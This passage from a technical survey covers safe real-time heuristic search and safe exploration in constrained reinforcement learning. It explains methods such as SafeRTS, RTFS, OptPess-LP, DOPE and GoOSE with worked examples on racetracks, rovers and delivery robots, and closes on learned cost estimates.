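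### Why the guarantee fails at dead ends

Now suppose corridor $a$ is a one-way ramp into a pit. The true remaining cost there is infinite, so the 2-minute estimate is still admissible and the robot still enters $a$. The planner finds that $a$ has no successors and correctly raises its estimate to infinity only after the robot is in the pit.

The proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on finite true costs to stop the estimates from rising. An agent in a larger dead end could drive around in it indefinitely while its estimates kept growing.

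More lookahead helps only if it reaches far enough to find the pit. With two expansions before the first move, the planner would have found this pit and sent the robot to $b$. If the pit were one step further down the ramp, the planner would have needed three.

### Collisions in traffic and on the racetrack

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) tested LSS-LRTA* on two simulated problems with dead ends. In both, the planner had a correct model and every action had one known result, so any collision came from the planner's choices, not from errors in the model.

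The first problem is a version of the traffic problem that Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015) introduced. An agent must cross a 50-by-50 grid from the upper left to the lower right without touching any moving obstacles. Each cell has a 50% chance of being an obstacle's starting position and a 10% chance of being a bunker, which obstacles can't enter. The obstacles move one cell per step and bounce off bunkers and the edges of the grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay still. Its estimate is the number of moves to the goal on an empty grid. Cserna and colleagues generated 100 such grids.

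The second problem is a racetrack, where a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall. At each step, it can change its horizontal and vertical speeds by at most one cell per step. The tests used 25 starting positions on each of three tracks, with every position at least 90% as far from the finish as the most distant cell.

The racetrack estimate divides the remaining distance by an estimate of the car's highest achievable speed. The result never exceeds the true number of steps, so the estimate is admissible, but Cserna and colleagues call it "inherently dangerous". It favours states close to the finish, and the car usually gets closest in a given number of steps by driving fast.

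A crash can become unavoidable well before a fast car reaches the wall. Suppose the car is moving at 6 cells per step and slows by one before each move. It covers $5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15$ cells before it stops, so it can't stop in time if there is a wall 12 cells ahead. But a planner that looks only two steps ahead doesn't detect the crash, because the car can brake for those two steps, covering 9 cells, without hitting anything.

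In both problems, LSS-LRTA* had more collisions when it could expand fewer states per action. Even with 1,000 expansions per action, it failed to keep the agent safe in a significant fraction of the test cases.

In these tests, searching again after every step consistently worked worse than following the whole path to the frontier. However, Thomas, Ruml and Shimony (2024), in *Real-time Safe Interval Path Planning*, cite an earlier finding by Kiesel and colleagues that single steps work better. The best choice therefore probably depends on the problem.

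### Finding a way to safety before moving

Cserna and colleagues' solution is to move the agent only to "comfortable" states, which are either safe or have a path to a safe state that the planner has already found. The user supplies a safety predicate, a test that marks certain states as safe because the agent can probably still reach a goal from them. For example, the agent is safe in a bunker in the traffic problem, and the car is safe when stationary on the racetrack.

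The first two methods tested were simple. Simple safe search explores all sequences of up to 10 actions until it finds a safe state, then spends the remaining time searching for the goal. It was much safer than LSS-LRTA*, but it made the car slow, because if the planner looks only $k$ steps ahead for a place to stop, the car can never go faster than $k-1$ cells per step. The other method, S0, runs LSS-LRTA* and uses any safe states it happens to generate. It also did better than LSS-LRTA*, but couldn't reliably keep the agent safe.

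Their main algorithm, SafeRTS, actively searches for safe states. It uses a second estimate, $d_{\text{safe}}(n)$, for the number of actions between state $n$ and the nearest safe state. Before each move, it works as follows:

1. It runs A* towards the goal for a small number of expansions, initially 10.
2. It takes the frontier state with the lowest $f$ and searches from there for a safe state, expanding states with the lowest $d_{\text{safe}}$ first. This search may use as many expansions as the first step.
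3. If it finds a safe state, it stores the path and resets the number of expansions to 10. Otherwise, it doubles the number. It then returns to the first step, unless time has run out.
4. When time runs out, it marks every explored state that leads to a comfortable state as comfortable too, and updates $h$ in the same way as LSS-LRTA*.
5. It finds the frontier state with the lowest $f$ whose path includes a comfortable state, and moves the agent to the last comfortable state on that path.

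If there is no such path, the agent stays where it is, provided the problem allows it, and the planner continues the same search.

Suppose the most promising frontier state has the car moving at 6 cells per step with the wall 12 cells ahead. The planner can't find a way to stop from there, but it finds one from an earlier state on the same path, where the car is slower. SafeRTS moves the car only as far as that earlier state and searches again. If it finds nothing better, the car can still follow the stored path and stop.

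SafeRTS never failed in these tests, although that doesn't rule out a small failure rate. It also reached the goal sooner than the other real-time planners. On the racetrack, it averaged a higher speed than the two simpler safe methods because it focused on proving that promising states were safe instead of checking everything nearby.

### When the distance to safety is too optimistic

The estimate $d_{\text{safe}}$ can also be too low. In the traffic problem, it is the distance to the nearest bunker, ignoring obstacles. On the racetrack, it is the larger of the car's horizontal and vertical speeds, which is the number of steps the car needs to stop on an open road. For the car 12 cells from the wall, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 6, but the true distance to safety is infinite.

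Such an error can't make a dead end count as comfortable. SafeRTS uses $d_{\text{safe}}$ only to decide which states to expand first when it looks for safety, so a low value isn't proof. The proof is a path of actions in the model that ends in a safe state. Like the upper bound that certified a branch under a hazard limit, this path shows that the agent has at least one acceptable way to continue.

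If $d_{\text{safe}}$ is badly wrong, the search may try one blocked path after another and run out of time before proving that a state is safe. The agent then takes a slower route or waits, even though the state may be safe. An optimistic $d_{\text{safe}}$ in SafeRTS therefore mostly delays the agent, whereas an optimistic $h$ in LSS-LRTA* led the car towards the wall.

A safety proof depends on the model and the predicate being correct. An obstacle missing from the model could block the path to a bunker. The predicate can also be wrong. A stationary car is safe on the simulated track, but Cserna suggests that a safe state on a motorway might be one where the car has pulled over to the side of the road.

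### What the SafeRTS theorems assume

Cserna and colleagues prove that SafeRTS keeps the agent safe and eventually brings it to a goal under these conditions:

- The state space is finite.
- The estimate $h$ is admissible and consistent.
- Every action costs at least some fixed positive amount.
- The start and the goal are safe states.
- The agent can reach the goal from every safe state.
- The agent can stay where it is in every safe state.

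The theorems apply to a version of SafeRTS with a stricter rule for choosing where to go. The agent must move to the safe state that A* expanded most recently, and a comfortable state isn't enough. On the racetrack, every path the car commits to therefore ends with the car at a standstill. If the search hasn't expanded a safe state yet, the agent waits while the planner keeps searching.

The agent therefore always ends its moves in safe states, from which it can reach the goal. The rest of the proof follows the loop argument for LSS-LRTA*. The agent doesn't always move to the state with the lowest $f$, but Cserna and colleagues show that every loop still raises at least one estimate.

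The tests did not fully match these conditions. In the traffic problem, the agent didn't always start in a bunker, and moving obstacles might make the goal unreachable from one. The experiments also used the more permissive rule in the fifth step above, because it seemed to perform slightly better. The tested version's perfect record is therefore an experimental result, even on the racetrack, where the conditions on the problem hold.

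### Why no algorithm can be safe in every problem

No real-time algorithm can guarantee that the agent will reach a goal in every problem. Cserna and colleagues prove this using a one-way path that forks, with the only goal on one branch and a dead end on the other. Suppose the algorithm can expand at most $k$ states before the agent has to choose. Each branch begins with a stretch of $k+1$ states, and the values of $h$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ are the same on both stretches. The planner can't reach the end of either stretch in time, so it can't tell the branches apart, and whichever one it chooses, the goal could be on the other.

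Requiring admissible estimates doesn't help, because every finite estimate is admissible on the branch that leads to the dead end. A faster computer doesn't help either, since a larger $k$ only requires longer identical stretches.

The proof assumes that the agent has to move. If it could wait at the fork and keep extending the same search, the planner would eventually find the goal. The designer can therefore improve safety more by giving the agent places to wait than by giving it somewhat more lookahead. Cserna and colleagues add that if the predicate recognises very few states as safe, it will be hard for any algorithm to stay safe and still make progress.

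### How much effort to spend on safety

SafeRTS spends up to half of its expansions on safety proofs, so it searches less far towards the goal than LSS-LRTA*. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) shows that some of this effort is wasted. SafeRTS may try to prove a frontier state safe and then explore beyond it. Any undiscovered path from that state to safety must then cross the new frontier. A proof started at that crossing would be shorter and would make the same earlier states comfortable.

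Their improved method, the Real-time Framework for Safety (RTFS), therefore finishes exploring before it starts any proofs. The user sets the share of expansions for each task. If a proof attempt explores every continuation without finding a safe state, the starting state is a dead end, and RTFS records it. In tests with SafeRTS, recording dead ends would have saved only 0.5% to 2.5% of expansions.

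To compare the methods, Cserna and colleagues designed a problem called Airspace. An agent has to fly a set distance, and at each step it moves forward by a number of cells equal to its altitude. It can climb, descend or stay level. Altitudes 0 and 1 are free of obstacles and count as safe. Above them, each cell has the same probability $p$ of containing an obstacle, so flying higher is faster but more dangerous. The chance of hitting something during one level step at altitude $a$ is

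$$1 - (1-p)^a.$$

With $p = 0.05$, this is about 14% at altitude 3 and 62% at altitude 19. Cserna and colleagues measured how many states at each altitude had a path down to safety, and how much work it took to find one:

| Altitude | Share of states with a path to safety | Average steps to safety | Average expansions per successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 9 | 10 |
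| 11 | 0.64 | 16 | 21 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 0.06 | 32 | 68 |

The safety estimate in Airspace is the altitude minus 1, so it is 18 at altitude 19. But 94% of the states at that altitude had no path to safety, and in the rest the path took 32 steps on average, so the estimate is most misleading where the agent is in the most danger.

All the planners avoided dead ends in every test, so the results only show differences in speed. In Airspace, the version of RTFS that divided its effort equally was faster than SafeRTS. The traffic results were inconclusive. On one racetrack, the RTFS car had a higher average speed, but with small and medium amounts of lookahead it took longer to finish than the SafeRTS car. Cserna and colleagues suspect that the cars on this track revisited many states. Even a version of LSS-LRTA* with a perfect dead-end detector became up to 50 times slower as its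 lookahead increased.

In a version of Airspace with fewer obstacles, the agent flew faster as the share of expansions that RTFS used for exploration fell from 80% to 10%. At 10%, with the other 90% going to safety proofs, the planner could complete the longer proofs it needed before the agent could fly high. Performance also fluctuated more at this setting.

Combining the 10% setting with a slightly inflated estimate of the remaining cost doubled the average speed compared with the equal split. The inflated estimate makes the search tree deeper and narrower, so each successful proof covers more of the states leading up to it. Cserna and colleagues do not recommend these settings for other problems.

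### Backup plans for driving

Cserna's dissertation applies the same idea to city driving. Some planners guarantee safety by requiring every plan to end with the car at a standstill, so the car has to start slowing down within the planned stretch even if the road ahead will probably be clear. Cserna's method, SafeTLP, first finds a fast trajectory without requiring a stop, then looks for a way to stop from the end of it. If there is none, SafeTLP works backwards along the trajectory until it finds a point from which the car can stop.

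Because the car normally makes a new plan before it reaches that point, it rarely has to carry out the stop. SafeTLP can therefore allow harder braking in the backup plan than passengers would find comfortable. If it can't find a stop from any point on the fast trajectory, it searches all the alternatives. Its worst-case number of expansions is at most twice that of a planner that requires a stop from the outset.

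In a simulation with a 100-metre stretch of road, SafeTLP planned much faster than the conventional method and the car had a higher average speed. Some of the gain in speed may come from harder braking rather than from the search method, because SafeTLP allowed braking at 1.6 to 2.2 m/s² in an emergency, while the limits for comfortable braking were 0.8 to 1.5 m/s².

### Other assumptions about the unexplored part

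Some recent robot planners still move towards the best-looking frontier state, as LSS-LRTA* does. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes PACHS, a motion planner for robots that handle objects. If PACHS hasn't found a complete path within its time limit, for instance 3 seconds, it picks the frontier option with the best $f$ and the robot carries out the first few actions towards it. In a task with dead ends, the robot would need a separate safety check, because this rule alone could lead it into one.

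The designer can do part of that check in advance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis uses a model of the robot's motion to compute the states from which the robot can no longer avoid a collision. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) uses values from this analysis to guide a graph search for indoor robots and to prune branches. This pruning would fit easily into SafeRTS, since Cserna and colleagues assume that the planner discards any state that an available detector identifies as a dead end.

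Another option is to assume that things will go badly beyond the explored part. In *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*, Osogami and Takahashi (2019) describe a planner that considers different possible events only up to a set depth, then follows a single pessimistic scenario. This lets it look much further ahead in the same time, which helps it detect distant dangers. They demonstrated the method in Pommerman, a game with several competing agents. A planner that assumes the worst may reject safe moves, much as RAMCP did before it had explored enough successful paths.

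Researchers disagree about whether real-time planners should be optimistic even about the objective cost. *Thinking Too Much* discusses cases in which more lookahead leads to worse decisions. Luštrek found that admissible, consistent estimates prevent this in small artificial search trees. Sadikov and Bratko found that pessimistic estimates prevent it in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. Every move in that puzzle is reversible, so the second result may not hold in problems with dead ends. In *Beliefs We Can Believe in*, Fickert, Gu and colleagues (2020) instead use data to account for errors in the estimates.

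### Moving obstacles and plans for every start time

Moving obstacles also make it harder to update the estimates correctly. Thomas and colleagues describe a delivery robot at a pedestrian crossing with a red light. If the planner records the crossing as permanently blocked, its estimate becomes too high and the robot may never reach its goal. But requiring the estimate to be admissible at every moment can make it too low to be useful.

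In one example, a direct road to the goal takes 1 unit of time but doesn't open until time 80. A detour takes 1 unit to enter and another 10 to complete. Because the direct road will eventually open, the planner keeps estimating that the goal is 1 unit from the start. The robot enters the detour, but reaching the goal by going back then appears to take only 2 units in total, so it turns round. It goes back and forth until the road opens, even though the detour would have taken 11 units. The robot stays safe, but the optimistic estimate makes it waste a lot of time.

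Thomas and colleagues solve this by making the estimate depend on the departure time, so the planner can record that the direct road is a poor choice now but will be a good one later. They tested three such methods on four maps with moving obstacles. On a video game map, one of them reached the goal significantly sooner than the method with a single estimate when there was little planning time.

If there is time before the agent sets off, the planner can do this work then. In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) calculate the best plan for every possible start time in advance. In their example, a robot delivering food can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute one, but a train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40. The robot should take the faster road if the food is ready by 3:20, and the slower road if it is ready between 3:20 and 3:30. From 3:30,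 it is quicker to wait for the train to pass and then take the faster road.

When the food is ready, the robot only has to look up the right plan. In tests on difficult problems, agents that replanned often failed, while agents with plans for every start time could quickly find the best one. The number of plans grows at most in proportion to the size of the problem. However, the planner must know in advance all the times when each place and action will be safe.

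## Exploring when the hazards are unknown

SafeRTS could prove that a state was safe because its model already contained every obstacle. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has no such model, so expanding a branch no longer corrects a low estimate. The agent learns an action's constraint cost by sensing the hazard from nearby, or by taking the action and measuring the result. The delivery robot might have to drive over the broken paving to find out how much damage the paving does.

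### The freespace assumption

Robots often cross unmapped ground by assuming that it is clear. In the method described in *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1997), the robot plans a shortest path as if all unknown terrain were passable, follows it, and replans whenever it detects an obstacle on the path.

*Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, by Koenig and Likhachev, illustrates this with a robot on a grid that can sense its eight neighbouring cells. To get from cell B1 to cell E3, the robot plans a three-move path through C1 and D2. When it reaches C1, it senses that D2 is blocked, so it goes through D1 and E2 instead and arrives after four moves. A robot that treated all unknown cells as blocked would have had no plan and never left B1.

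The assumption gives every unknown move its lowest possible cost, so the planned length is an admissible estimate of the true shortest path. The robot also can't replan forever, because it either follows its current path to the goal or discovers a blocked connection, and it can discover each blocked connection only once.

The detours are usually tolerable. Mugdal, Tovey and Koenig prove in *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods* that on a map with $n$ cells the robot makes at most on the order of $n \log^2 n$ moves, or $n \log n$ if the map is a grid. Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003) show in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* that the method is not optimal in the worst case, but not very far from it.

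These proofs rely on mistakes being harmless. In the model Mugdal and colleagues use, a robot that tries to enter a blocked cell stays where it is and learns that the cell is blocked. Koenig and colleagues assume the robot can travel every connection in both directions, so it can always turn back. If an unknown cell contains a pit that the robot can't sense from outside, the proofs no longer apply.

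The assumption is also unsafe when damage builds up. Suppose the delivery robot assumes that unknown paving does no damage, but each of three stretches does 2 units. If it can learn a stretch's damage only by driving over it, it may exceed its limit of 4 on the third stretch, even though every estimate was admissible.

A planner can search optimistically and still check each movement separately. *SCOPE* (2026), a planner for unknown space, certifies each action before the robot carries it out. Its completeness theorem covers only the search, and a separate analysis covers the safety of the movements. If time runs out, the planner reports that the search is incomplete, not that no route exists.

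### Confidence bounds and the 738 trials

Some hazards vary from one trial to the next, so the agent has to estimate their average cost from a sample. Suppose an action's constraint cost is always between 0 and 1, and its average must not exceed 0.35. The agent has measured a mean of 0.30. For $n$ independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the measured mean $\hat c$,

$$\hat c \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

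that contains the true average with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05. After 82 trials the half-width is 0.15, so the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45. An optimistic agent admits the action because the lower end is below the limit, while a pessimistic agent refuses it because the upper end is above the limit. If the mean stays at 0.30, the pessimistic agent can't admit the action until the half-width falls to 0.05. Cutting the half-width to a third takes nine times as many trials, or about 738.

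The two tests resemble pruning or certifying a branch with lower and upper bounds, but their guarantee is weaker. An admissible estimate is a lower bound by construction, whereas a 95% interval can miss the true average up to one time in twenty. If the whole interval is too high, even the optimistic test may reject a feasible action, and if it is too low, the pessimistic test may accept an unsafe one.

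The risk of error also grows with the number of intervals. To keep the chance of any error across 100 actions to at most 5%, an agent could set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 for each action. The pessimist would then need 1,659 trials instead of 738, and even more if it rechecked the interval after every trial.

It isn't obvious where the pessimist can get those trials. Before the first one, the cost could be anything from 0 to 1, so the pessimist refuses the action and learns nothing about it. The optimist avoids this problem by trying the action.

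### Optimism in constrained learning

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse the harm this optimism can do. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is a problem like the ones i-dual solves, with uncertain outcomes and limits on expected costs. In their setting, the agent acts in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and doesn't initially know the costs or the probabilities of the outcomes.

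Their algorithm, OptCMDP, records the average objective cost $\bar c$ and the average constraint cost $\bar d$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. It then subtracts a margin from both:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \bar c(s,a) - \beta(s,a), \qquad \tilde d(s,a) = \bar d(s,a) - \beta(s,a).$$

The margin $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. OptCMDP also keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability. Before each episode, it uses a linear program to find the policy and the plausible model that together give the lowest objective cost within the limit. The agent follows that policy and updates its averages.

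With high probability, all the true values lie within their ranges. When they do, the best feasible policy always passes the test, just as an admissible estimate never prunes a feasible plan. The policy OptCMDP picks may still exceed the limit, because it only has to be feasible in the most favourable plausible model.

Efroni and colleagues bound both the lost reward, which here means the extra objective cost compared with the best feasible policy, and the total constraint violation. Apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow as a power of $K$, both are at most on the order of

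$$\sqrt{S N H^4 K},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $N$ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

The earlier example roughly shows where the $\sqrt{K}$ comes from. If the measured mean were 0.45, the optimist would drop the action after 185 trials, and the total excess over the limit would be about 18.5 units. If the mean were 0.36, the optimist would need 18,445 trials to drop it, and the total excess would be 184 units. A smaller violation takes longer to detect, so it can add up to more. Over 10,000 episodes, the worst case is an action about 0.014 over the limit, which adds up to about 136 units. Over a million episodes, which is a hundred times as many, the worst total is about 1,358 units, or ten times as much.

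The average violation per episode therefore falls towards zero, but the total can keep growing. The bound also barely constrains any single episode, so the agent may badly exceed the limit early on. This could be acceptable for a limit on energy use, where the agent can offset a day of overuse by using less later, but it is a poor guarantee for a robot that one bad episode could destroy.

Efroni and colleagues also study faster algorithms that, like CARL, turn the limits into penalties with adjustable weights. These algorithms have a weaker guarantee because it allows "error cancellations". An agent that is 0.10 over the limit in half its episodes and 0.10 under it in the rest has a total violation of zero by this measure. According to *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), recent work has increasingly obtained guarantees that don't allow cancellation. That paper studies agents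 that must learn the limit as well as the costs.

A designer may care more about the final policy than about violations while learning it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers two versions of this problem. Its algorithm plans with a looser limit, $b + \tau$, if the final policy may slightly exceed the limit $b$, and with a tighter one, $b - \Delta$, if it may not exceed $b$ at all. Safe exploration, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines it, is more demanding because every policy the agent follows while learning must be safe, including the first.

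### Safe starting policies and OptPess-LP

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) meet this stricter requirement with OptPess-LP, an algorithm that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about constraint cost. It adds a margin to both estimates, which makes rarely tried actions look more rewarding, encouraging the agent to try them, but also more dangerous, discouraging it.

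The agent needs a starting policy that it knows to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected constraint cost $c^0$ is below the limit $\tau$. OptPess-LP works as follows:

1. It calculates a pessimistic cost for the starting policy from the data so far. If this is at least halfway from $c^0$ to $\tau$, the agent follows the starting policy for another episode.
2. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward.

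With high probability, no policy the agent follows exceeds the limit, and the total lost reward still grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

A safe starting policy also shows where the 738 trials can come from. Suppose its average cost is 0.10 and the agent switches to the untried action in a share $p$ of episodes. Even if that action always costs 1, the average stays within the limit as long as

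$$p + 0.10\,(1-p) \le 0.35,$$

so $p$ can be about 0.28. After 82 trials, the upper bound on the action's cost has fallen to 0.45 and $p$ can be 0.71. If the mean stays at 0.30 and the agent keeps raising $p$ as the bound falls, it can complete 738 trials in just under 900 episodes. Liu and colleagues use a similar mixture of the best policy and the starting policy in their proof.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that such results assume the violation in a single step has a known maximum and the agent knows how much slack the safe policy leaves. If the untried action could cost 1,000 instead of 1, $p$ would fall to about one episode in 4,000. If the starting policy used the whole limit, $p$ would be zero.

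OptPess-LP's pessimism may make its first phase very long, because the algorithm evaluates every policy, including the starting one, in a model that it has to learn. The proven maximum number of episodes in this phase grows with $H^4 S^3 A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, that product is 160 million, before constants and logarithms. The true number may be far lower.

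If the agent doesn't know the cost of its safe policy, it can first run the policy enough times to estimate that cost. If it has no safe policy, Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which keeps the total violation below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. However, the agent may exceed the limit in early episodes, and later caution can again cancel out earlier violations in the total.

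### DOPE and the experiments

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) argue that OptPess-LP is too pessimistic to explore well. Their algorithm keeps the optimistic reward and pessimistic constraint cost, but also assumes the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does.

A favourable model could make a dangerous policy look safe, so DOPE adds an extra margin to the constraint cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the total margin that a policy incurs for uncertainty about transitions. DOPE accepts the policy only if its expected constraint cost in the favourable model is at most $\bar C - \epsilon$, where $\bar C$ is the limit. Bura and colleagues prove that the true cost can exceed the cost in the favourable model by at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

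$$\text{true cost} \le (\bar C - \epsilon) + \epsilon = \bar C.$$

DOPE also starts with a known safe policy, but the number of episodes it needs grows with $S^2$ instead of $S^3$. In the example with 20 states, this reduces the number from 160 million to 8 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on two small simulated problems. In one, a wireless station sends packets to a media player and must keep the player's buffer from running empty. The station can use a fast service in at most 5 of every 10 steps on average. In the other, an agent moves around a circle of three states and may use one of its two actions at most 3 times in 6 steps on average. The starting policies for OptPess-LP and DOPE used only 20% of the limit.

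Over 20 runs of each problem, DOPE and OptPess-LP had a total violation of zero. OptCMDP had large violations in both problems, though it learned the streaming task fastest. OptPess-LP kept using its starting policy for long stretches, while DOPE switched to better policies much sooner. The violations were sums of expected excess cost, so a total of zero doesn't mean every run stayed within the limit.

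Later work loses less performance to pessimism but still requires a safe policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses tighter pessimistic cost estimates and assumes a strictly safe baseline, because the agent would otherwise struggle to meet the limit at the start. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes the same assumption and extends safety in every episode to problems where the agent describes states by numerical features instead of listing them all.

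### How GoOSE gathers evidence from safe places

An agent can sometimes learn about a dangerous action without taking it. If hazards change gradually from place to place, measurements on safe ground also provide evidence about nearby ground. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) uses this idea in GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration).

Each place $x$ has an unknown safety value $q(x)$, which must be at least zero. GoOSE starts from a few places that the user knows to be safe. From noisy measurements, it calculates a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on each safety value. It also assumes that the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$. It then maintains two sets:

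- The pessimistic safe set contains each place $x$ for which some known safe place $z$ satisfies $l(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0$.
- The optimistic safe set contains each place $x$ for which some known safe place $z$ satisfies $u(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \epsilon \ge 0$, where $\epsilon$ is the required measurement accuracy.

GoOSE also removes places that the agent can't reach and return from safely, which keeps it out of dead ends.

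An ordinary planner or optimiser proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent may go there. Otherwise, the agent takes measurements at safe places until GoOSE can add the target to the pessimistic set or rule it out.

Suppose a rover's safety value at its current position is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the value changes by at most 0.1 per metre. Everything within 4 metres is certainly safe, and places up to 8 metres away might be, ignoring $\epsilon$. The rover's target is a rock 6 metres away, so it measures the safety value again at its current position. If the interval narrows to 0.65–0.75, everything within 6.5 metres is safe and the rover can go to the rock. If it narrows to 0.45–0.55, measurements from this position can never show that the rock is safe. The rover can then move closer and measure there, or give up on the rock if no safe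 position would help.

The pessimistic set stays safe for a simple reason, which *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out for a similar method. The first places are safe by assumption. Whenever the agent adds a new place $x$ because of a safe place $z$,

$$q(x) \ge q(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge l(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0,$$

so $x$ is safe too. The argument holds as long as the confidence bounds are correct and the value really changes no faster than $L$.

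GoOSE uses optimism to choose where to gather evidence. In route planning, it ranks each possible target by the sum of a conservative estimate of the cost to reach it and an optimistic estimate of the cost from it to the goal. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee holds with any ranking, so a poor ranking only wastes measurements.

They tested GoOSE on terrain maps from 16 sites on Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25°. The table compares GoOSE and another method, SEO, with SMDP, an earlier method that explores the safe area without regard to the goal:

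| Method | Measurements before finding a path | Cost of exploring | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

SEO explored at a far lower cost but can't guarantee that it will find a path when one exists. The comparison doesn't include violations. The tests also replaced the theorem's confidence setting with a fixed one that made exploration more efficient, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

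### When pessimism leaves the agent stuck

Efroni and colleagues say that methods designed to stay at least as good as a known policy perform poorly in practice because they are too conservative. The confidence example shows how this can happen. If the measured mean were 0.34 instead of 0.30, the pessimist would need 18,445 trials to allow the action, and at exactly 0.35 no number of trials would be enough.

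More data doesn't always let an agent expand its safe area. Suppose the rover's safe area ends at a place with a safety value of 0.5, and the next place it can stop is 10 metres away. If the safety value can change by at most 0.1 per metre, the rover can never certify a place more than 5 metres away, even if it measures the edge perfectly. The next place may still be safe, with a large safe region beyond it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its method can't discover safe policies disconnected from the known ones, because the agent would have to follow a possibly unsafe policy to reach them.

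That paper therefore judges the agent only by what it can reach safely. Its method explores until it can certify every reachable policy that is safe by at least a small margin. This is a reasonable standard for an agent that must never break the limit, but it doesn't help a user whose goal lies beyond the gap.

The designer can also start the agent with a cautious policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, which can learn this starting policy from existing data. In a test on real hardware, SOOPER improved on the policy and kept within the constraint while it learned. In a simulated balancing task, more pessimism made the agent meet the constraint more reliably with little loss of performance, although the paper describes a trade-off between pessimism and exploration as inherent. Collecting the existing data may have involved some risk, so this approach can move the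 dangerous trials earlier instead of avoiding them.

For settings where a single mistake could do arbitrarily large harm, *Learning When Not to Learn* proposes letting the agent abstain, which works only where abstaining is safe.

The designer could instead let the agent violate the safety constraint to a limited extent. A delivery company might accept 185 trips over slightly rough paving to find out whether a shortcut is worth using, because it can replace a worn wheel. A rover that could fall into a crater is better off staying on the known plateau, even if the far side later turns out to be safe.

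## Learned cost estimates and language-model agents

Many planners now get their cost estimates from a neural network trained on past runs, or ask a language model how promising a state looks. This works in problems that are too large for a backward search from the goal, or where nobody can write a formula for the remaining cost. But a learned estimate can be too high in one state and too low in another, and unlike the confidence bounds in the last section, it usually has no stated probability of error.

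Neither of the earlier proofs applies when a learned estimate may be too high. The A* proof requires $h \le h^*$ along a lowest-cost plan, and the proof for the pruning rule requires $h_c \le h_c^*$ along every feasible plan. If a learned $h_c$ is too high, the planner can discard its only feasible plan.

Underestimates can also do more harm here than in A* and i-dual. Those algorithms replace every estimate with a recorded cost before they return a plan, so a low estimate only wastes time. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead in a 200-step task chooses an action using a total that still includes the network's guess about the other 180 steps. If the network also supplies the model of the world, the first 20 steps are predictions too. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) states that its planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the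 real environment.

### Why training pushes cost estimates down

Learned estimates of constraint cost tend to be too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to the training method. Many methods train the estimate for one state on the estimate for the next. When the agent is over its limit, the estimate is updated as if the agent will next take the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that estimate is often too low.

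Suppose several actions all have a true cost of 3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The errors average zero, but the lower of two such estimates averages 2.5, and the lowest of ten is almost always 2. The update then passes this underestimate back to earlier states.

Gao and colleagues checked two established learning methods by comparing their cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds a cost to states that resemble them. It significantly reduced violations with about the same performance, but it can't raise the estimate for hazards unlike those the agent has already encountered.

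These methods learn a policy directly, without tree search. A planner that searches with such a learned cost estimate picks the most favourable values a second time.

### How search selects for error

Suppose a learned risk check wrongly passes an infeasible branch with probability 0.05, independently for each branch. The probability that at least one of $n$ infeasible branches passes is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

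which is 0.40 for 10 branches and 0.99 for 100. On average, 5 of the 100 pass. The hazardous plans are often the quick ones, so the planner may well prefer one of those five to a feasible plan. Making the search larger makes this more likely, even though the check is as accurate as before.

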